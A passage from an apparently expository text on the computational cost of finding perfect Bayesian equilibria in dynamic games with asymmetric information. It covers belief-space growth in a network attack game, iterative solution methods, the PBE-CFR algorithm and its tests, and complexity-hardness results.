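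### Counting beliefs in the network game

In the network game, a player's private belief plays the same role as Ann's cost, and the number of possible private beliefs increases each round. Ouyang and colleagues note the general problem that the space of beliefs about private information grows as that information accumulates.

Splitting the odds slows this growth, because after a given public history only the number of "secure" signals of each accuracy matters, not their order. In round 5, for example, a user who has sent two requests has three accurate signals and two inaccurate ones. These five signals can form 32 sequences but lead to only 4 × 3 = 12 beliefs.

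The table counts the entries in one player's strategy, first with full histories and then with private beliefs in place of signal sequences.

| Round | Public histories | Signal sequences after each | Private beliefs after each (average) | Entries with full histories | Entries with private beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 3.5 | 16 | 14 |
| 3 | 16 | 8 | 5.5 | 128 | 88 |
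| 4 | 64 | 16 | 8 | 1,024 | 512 |
| 5 | 256 | 32 | 11 | 8,192 | 2,816 |

The saving is about threefold in round 5, but the values in the last column still grow exponentially because the number of public histories quadruples every round.

A structured strategy can also merge public histories that lead to the same public belief. For instance, if the actions reveal nothing, the public belief depends only on how many accurate signals each player has received, so round 5 has 5 × 5 = 25 public beliefs instead of 256. How many histories merge depends on the prescriptions, which are unknown until the program has solved the game.

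The steps also get harder in later rounds. In round 1 each player has two possible beliefs, so there are 3⁴ = 81 cases to check, as in the public-good game. In round 3 each player can have up to six beliefs, which gives up to 3¹² = 531,441 cases for a single public belief. In round 5 there are up to 3²⁴ cases, or about 282 billion. A program may not need to check them all, but it still has to find up to 24 probabilities at once.

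### How many public beliefs there are

The backward pass must cover every possible public belief, not just the 256 or fewer that arise in round 5. Each public belief contains a distribution over private beliefs for each player and each state of the network.

Suppose we allow only nine private beliefs (0.1, 0.2, and so on up to 0.9) and round all probabilities in the public belief to multiples of 0.1. There are 43,758 ways to distribute probability over these nine beliefs in steps of 0.1. A public belief needs four such distributions, so the grid has 43,758⁴ points, or about 3.7 × 10¹⁸.

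Most of these points can never occur, because a player's two distributions have to fit together. If an outsider who has seen only the actions has odds o that the network is secure, Bayes' rule requires

πA(ξ | secure) / πA(ξ | not secure) = (odds corresponding to ξ) / o

for every belief ξ that the attacker might hold. In the earlier example, this ratio was 7.8 for a belief of 0.992. Given the outsider's odds, one distribution therefore determines the other. This leaves at most 43,758² points, or about 1.9 billion, and fewer once we also require both players' distributions to imply the same odds for the outsider.

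The range of the summaries doesn't grow over time, and *Structured Equilibria for Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information and Dependent Types* argues that this makes structured equilibria less complicated to find. But the range is very large from the start. With 1.9 billion public beliefs and nine private beliefs at each, the grid needs about 17 billion entries per round, and it is still too coarse to distinguish a belief of 0.95 from one of 0.99. A table of full histories needs only 9,362 entries in total for the first five rounds, and doesn't need more than 17.2 billion for any single round until round 13.

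So the linear-time claim is most useful when something else keeps the public belief small, such as two fixed costs or the two integers in the model of patient buyers.

### Repeated forward and backward passes

The LQG game avoids most of this problem. The slopes of the strategies determine the whole sequence of matrices (the covariances and E), even if a player deviates. A ten-round game therefore needs ten sets of matrices, whereas in the network game every pair of actions can lead to a different public belief.

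Heydaribeni and Anastasopoulos rely on this in their numerical examples, where they alternate between forward and backward passes. In the backward pass, their program uses the previous strategies on the right-hand side of each equation, so it never solves a fixed-point equation within a round. It stops when no strategy coefficient changes by more than a chosen threshold. Each repetition takes time linear in the number of rounds, but Heydaribeni and Anastasopoulos don't prove that the repetitions converge.

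For the two-round project, one can calculate the speed of convergence by hand. If both partners repeatedly switch to their best replies, each repetition divides the error by about 40 near the equilibrium with slope 0.672. Near the other symmetric equilibrium, with slope −0.101, each repetition multiplies the error by about 29, so the search moves away from it.

The stopping rule measures how much the strategies change, not how much a player could gain by deviating. Checking the result would require calculating each player's best reply separately and comparing the payoffs.

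*Forward-Backward Dynamic Programming for LQG Dynamic Games with Partial and Asymmetric Information* compares its own passes, which also lack a convergence proof, to block coordinate descent. This method minimises a function by adjusting one group of variables at a time while holding the others fixed. In an ordinary minimisation, no adjustment can increase the function, so the method can't cycle back to a worse point. A game lacks this guarantee, because each player's adjustment may hurt the other and no common quantity has to fall.

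In the last round of the network game, for example, the user avoids the attacker while the attacker seeks out the user, so best replies can cycle without reaching the equilibrium, in which both players randomise.

### Finding a PBE in a finite game tree

Another family of methods changes strategies gradually, based on regret. A player's regret for an action is how much more she would have earned on average by always taking it. Under regret matching, she chooses each action with probability proportional to its accumulated regret, and ignores actions whose regret is negative. The strategies may keep changing, but in zero-sum games their averages approach an equilibrium.

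Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) applies this idea at every information set of a game tree and is a standard method for games such as poker. It finds a Nash equilibrium but may leave poor choices at information sets that the players never reach. CFR weights regret at an information set by the probability that the others' actions lead there, so it learns nothing at sets where that probability is zero.

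Konicki and colleagues remove these weights in PBE-CFR, an algorithm for two-player games that they published in 2026. It starts with equal probabilities for all actions and equal beliefs about all the points in each information set. It then repeats two operations:

- At each information set, it calculates the regret for every action using the current beliefs and strategies, as if play had already reached that point. It then updates the strategy by regret matching.
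- It recalculates the beliefs. Where the strategies can lead to an information set, it applies Bayes' rule. Elsewhere, it gives equal probability to the most plausible points and zero to the rest.

At the end, it averages the strategies from all repetitions and calculates the beliefs once more.

#### Which PBE it finds

PBE-CFR searches for a PBE in Bonanno's sense. This requires sequential rationality everywhere, Bayes' rule at every information set that the strategies can reach, and a plausibility ranking of the points in the game that fits the strategies and beliefs. The ranking fits if an action has positive probability exactly when it leaves the plausibility unchanged, and a point has positive belief exactly when no other point in its information set is more plausible.

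These conditions allow strange beliefs after an unexpected action. One example is the two-round network game in which nobody was supposed to attack in round 1. A user who has had two "secure" signals sends a request and sees an attack. Under Heydaribeni and Anastasopoulos's rule, her belief that the network is secure is 0.988. PBE-CFR gives every combination of network state and attacker's signals equal probability, because the strategies provide no basis for ranking them. The network is secure in half of these combinations, so her belief is 0.5. It would also be 0.5 if both her signals had been "not secure".

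The result of PBE-CFR doesn't have to be structured either, because the algorithm treats each information set separately. A player may therefore act differently after two histories that give her the same beliefs. This is an advantage in games like the sign game, where every equilibrium requires a player to do this.

#### What the paper proves about it

Konicki and colleagues prove that the running time is proportional to the number of repetitions, the number of points in the tree and the square of the largest number of actions. The time is therefore polynomial in the size of the tree, but the tree grows exponentially with the number of rounds. In the network game, each round multiplies the number of paths by 16, because there are four possible pairs of signals and four possible pairs of actions. A three-round game has 8,192 complete paths, a five-round game about 2.1 million and a ten-round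 game 2.2 trillion.

The convergence theorem covers only zero-sum games. It bounds the regret at each information set after n repetitions by Δ|A|/√n, where Δ is the range of the player's payoffs and |A| is the number of actions there. In the sign game, Alice's payoffs range from 0 to 2.1, so guaranteeing a regret of at most 0.01 takes (2.1 × 2/0.01)² = 176,400 repetitions.

The proof has a gap, however, because it assumes that the regret of the averaged strategies can't exceed the average regret during the repetitions. Suppose that in half of the repetitions of the sign game, Alice flips every minus and half of the pluses. In the other half, she flips no minuses and a tenth of the pluses. After a flip, Bob believes the current sign is plus with probability 2/3 in the first half and 0 in the second. These probabilities average 1/3, so his two actions would have done equally well on average.

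But Alice's averaged strategy flips half of the minuses and 0.3 of the pluses, so Bob's belief after a flip is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. At that belief, D is clearly better for him. Flips are 15 times as common in the first half of the repetitions, and CFR's weights would have reflected this. PBE-CFR may still avoid such sequences of strategies, but the proof doesn't show this.

#### Tests

Konicki and colleagues tested the accuracy of PBE-CFR on about 2,000 games derived from Goofspiel, a card game in which players bid for prizes. In each round of their version, a chance event occurs that neither player sees. Player 1 chooses one of four or five actions, and player 2 sees this choice before responding. The rewards depend on the chance event and both players' actions, and become public at the end of the round. These games aren't zero-sum, so the convergence theorem doesn't apply.

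The table shows the most a player could gain by changing one action at one information set, averaged over the games. Final payoffs were on the order of 10.

| Repetitions | Four actions | Five actions |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.0104 | 0.0113 |
| 1,000 | 0.0080 | 0.0099 |
| 2,000 | 0.0078 | 0.0097 |
| 5,000 | 0.0073 | 0.0096 |

The gains are small from the start, but they hardly shrink after 1,000 repetitions. Between 500 and 5,000 repetitions, they fall by 30% with four actions and 15% with five, while the bound for zero-sum games falls by 68%. So the strategies may be settling close to an equilibrium without converging to one.

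PBE-CFR usually took longer than CFR on the same games, but its running times were of the same order of magnitude. The full experiments, which included building the games from simulations, ran on a single processor core with 2 to 3 gigabytes of memory.

Konicki and colleagues also used PBE-CFR to choose which strategies to add to a simplified model of a larger game. In another variant of Goofspiel, this mostly gave better models than using CFR. In a bargaining game it made no clear difference, probably because players there often reveal their private information early, so beliefs matter little after that.

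Earlier algorithms were designed to compute sequential equilibria, which are stricter than perfect Bayesian equilibria. Konicki and colleagues describe one that takes exponential time and another that solves systems of polynomial equations symbolically but works only for small games.

### Hardness results

Hardness results show that a fast algorithm for one problem would also give fast algorithms for many others that nobody has been able to solve quickly. A slow algorithm doesn't prove that a problem is hard, since somebody may find a faster one.

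Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou proved that finding a Nash equilibrium of a game given as a table of payoffs is PPAD-complete with three or more players, and Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng extended this to two. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, though nobody knows a fast general method for finding one. A fast method for any PPAD-complete problem would give a fast method for every problem in the class.

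This result applies to structured PBE as well. Take any two-player table of payoffs, play it for one round and give the players signals that carry no information. Private beliefs then never change, and the structured PBEs are exactly the Nash equilibria of the table. Finding a structured PBE is therefore at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium. Similarly, Itzhak Gilboa and Eitan Zemel's proof that it is NP-hard to decide whether a game has an equilibrium with at least a given payoff carries over to structured equilibria. (Most computer scientists believe that NP-hard problems have no fast solution.)

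In both cases the difficulty grows with the number of actions, and the network game has only two per player. These results don't show how the difficulty grows with the number of rounds. There also seems to be no published result on how hard it is to decide whether a game has a structured PBE.

The last round of the network game is easier to solve than a general game. Suppose the user gains an extra r₁ + c for every attack on a secure network and c for every attack on an insecure one, while the attacker loses r₁ − c for every request on a secure network and gains c for every request on an insecure one. The two players' rewards then add up to zero. Neither player's adjustments depend on her own action, so her best replies stay the same. Linear programming solves such zero-sum games quickly. This method doesn't work in earlier rounds, because a player's action can influence what the other does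 later and therefore her own adjustments.

Daphne Koller and Nimrod Megiddo showed that in zero-sum game trees, one can find optimal strategies in time polynomial in the size of the tree if players remember everything they have seen and done. If players forget, finding the strategy with the best guaranteed payoff is NP-hard. This hardness result doesn't directly apply to structured PBEs. Structured strategies also ignore part of the history, but the equilibrium must withstand deviations by players who remember everything, whereas the hardness result concerns players who can't.

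Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that calculating a single decision-maker's best expected payoff is PSPACE-hard, a stronger property than NP-hardness, when the hidden state can change. Adding a second player who has no influence turns this problem into a game, so calculating equilibrium payoffs is at least as hard in games with a changing hidden state. In the proof, actions can change the state, so the result doesn't cover a fixed hidden state V.

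Updating beliefs can also be hard, even when everyone's strategy is known. *Bayesian Decision Making in Groups is Hard* (Hazła, Jadbabaie and colleagues, 2017) studies people who each receive one private signal about a fixed state and then repeatedly choose the action that suits the state they consider more likely. Each person cares only about the current round and sees only her neighbours' actions.

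The first two choices are easy to calculate. Each player first follows her own signal, so after one round she knows her neighbours' signals and can combine them with her own. By the third choice, her neighbours have reacted to people she can't see, and she has to work out which signals those people might have had. Hazła and colleagues prove that calculating the third choice is NP-hard, even if each signal has only two possible values.

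The proof by Hazła and colleagues translates a graph problem known to be hard into a network of people. The problem is to distinguish graphs in which about 85% of the points are enough to touch every edge from graphs in which at least 99.9% are needed. One person in the network should be almost certain of one state in the first case and of the other state in the second, so even a rough approximation of her belief would solve the graph problem. The result is about the worst case, and the researchers don't claim that such networks are common.

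The hardness result from Hazła and colleagues doesn't apply to the network game, where both players see all actions. They give a fast algorithm for networks in which each person also sees everyone her neighbours see, including groups in which everybody sees everybody. In the network game too, once a user knows the prescriptions, she can update her belief by adding up a few terms for each state.
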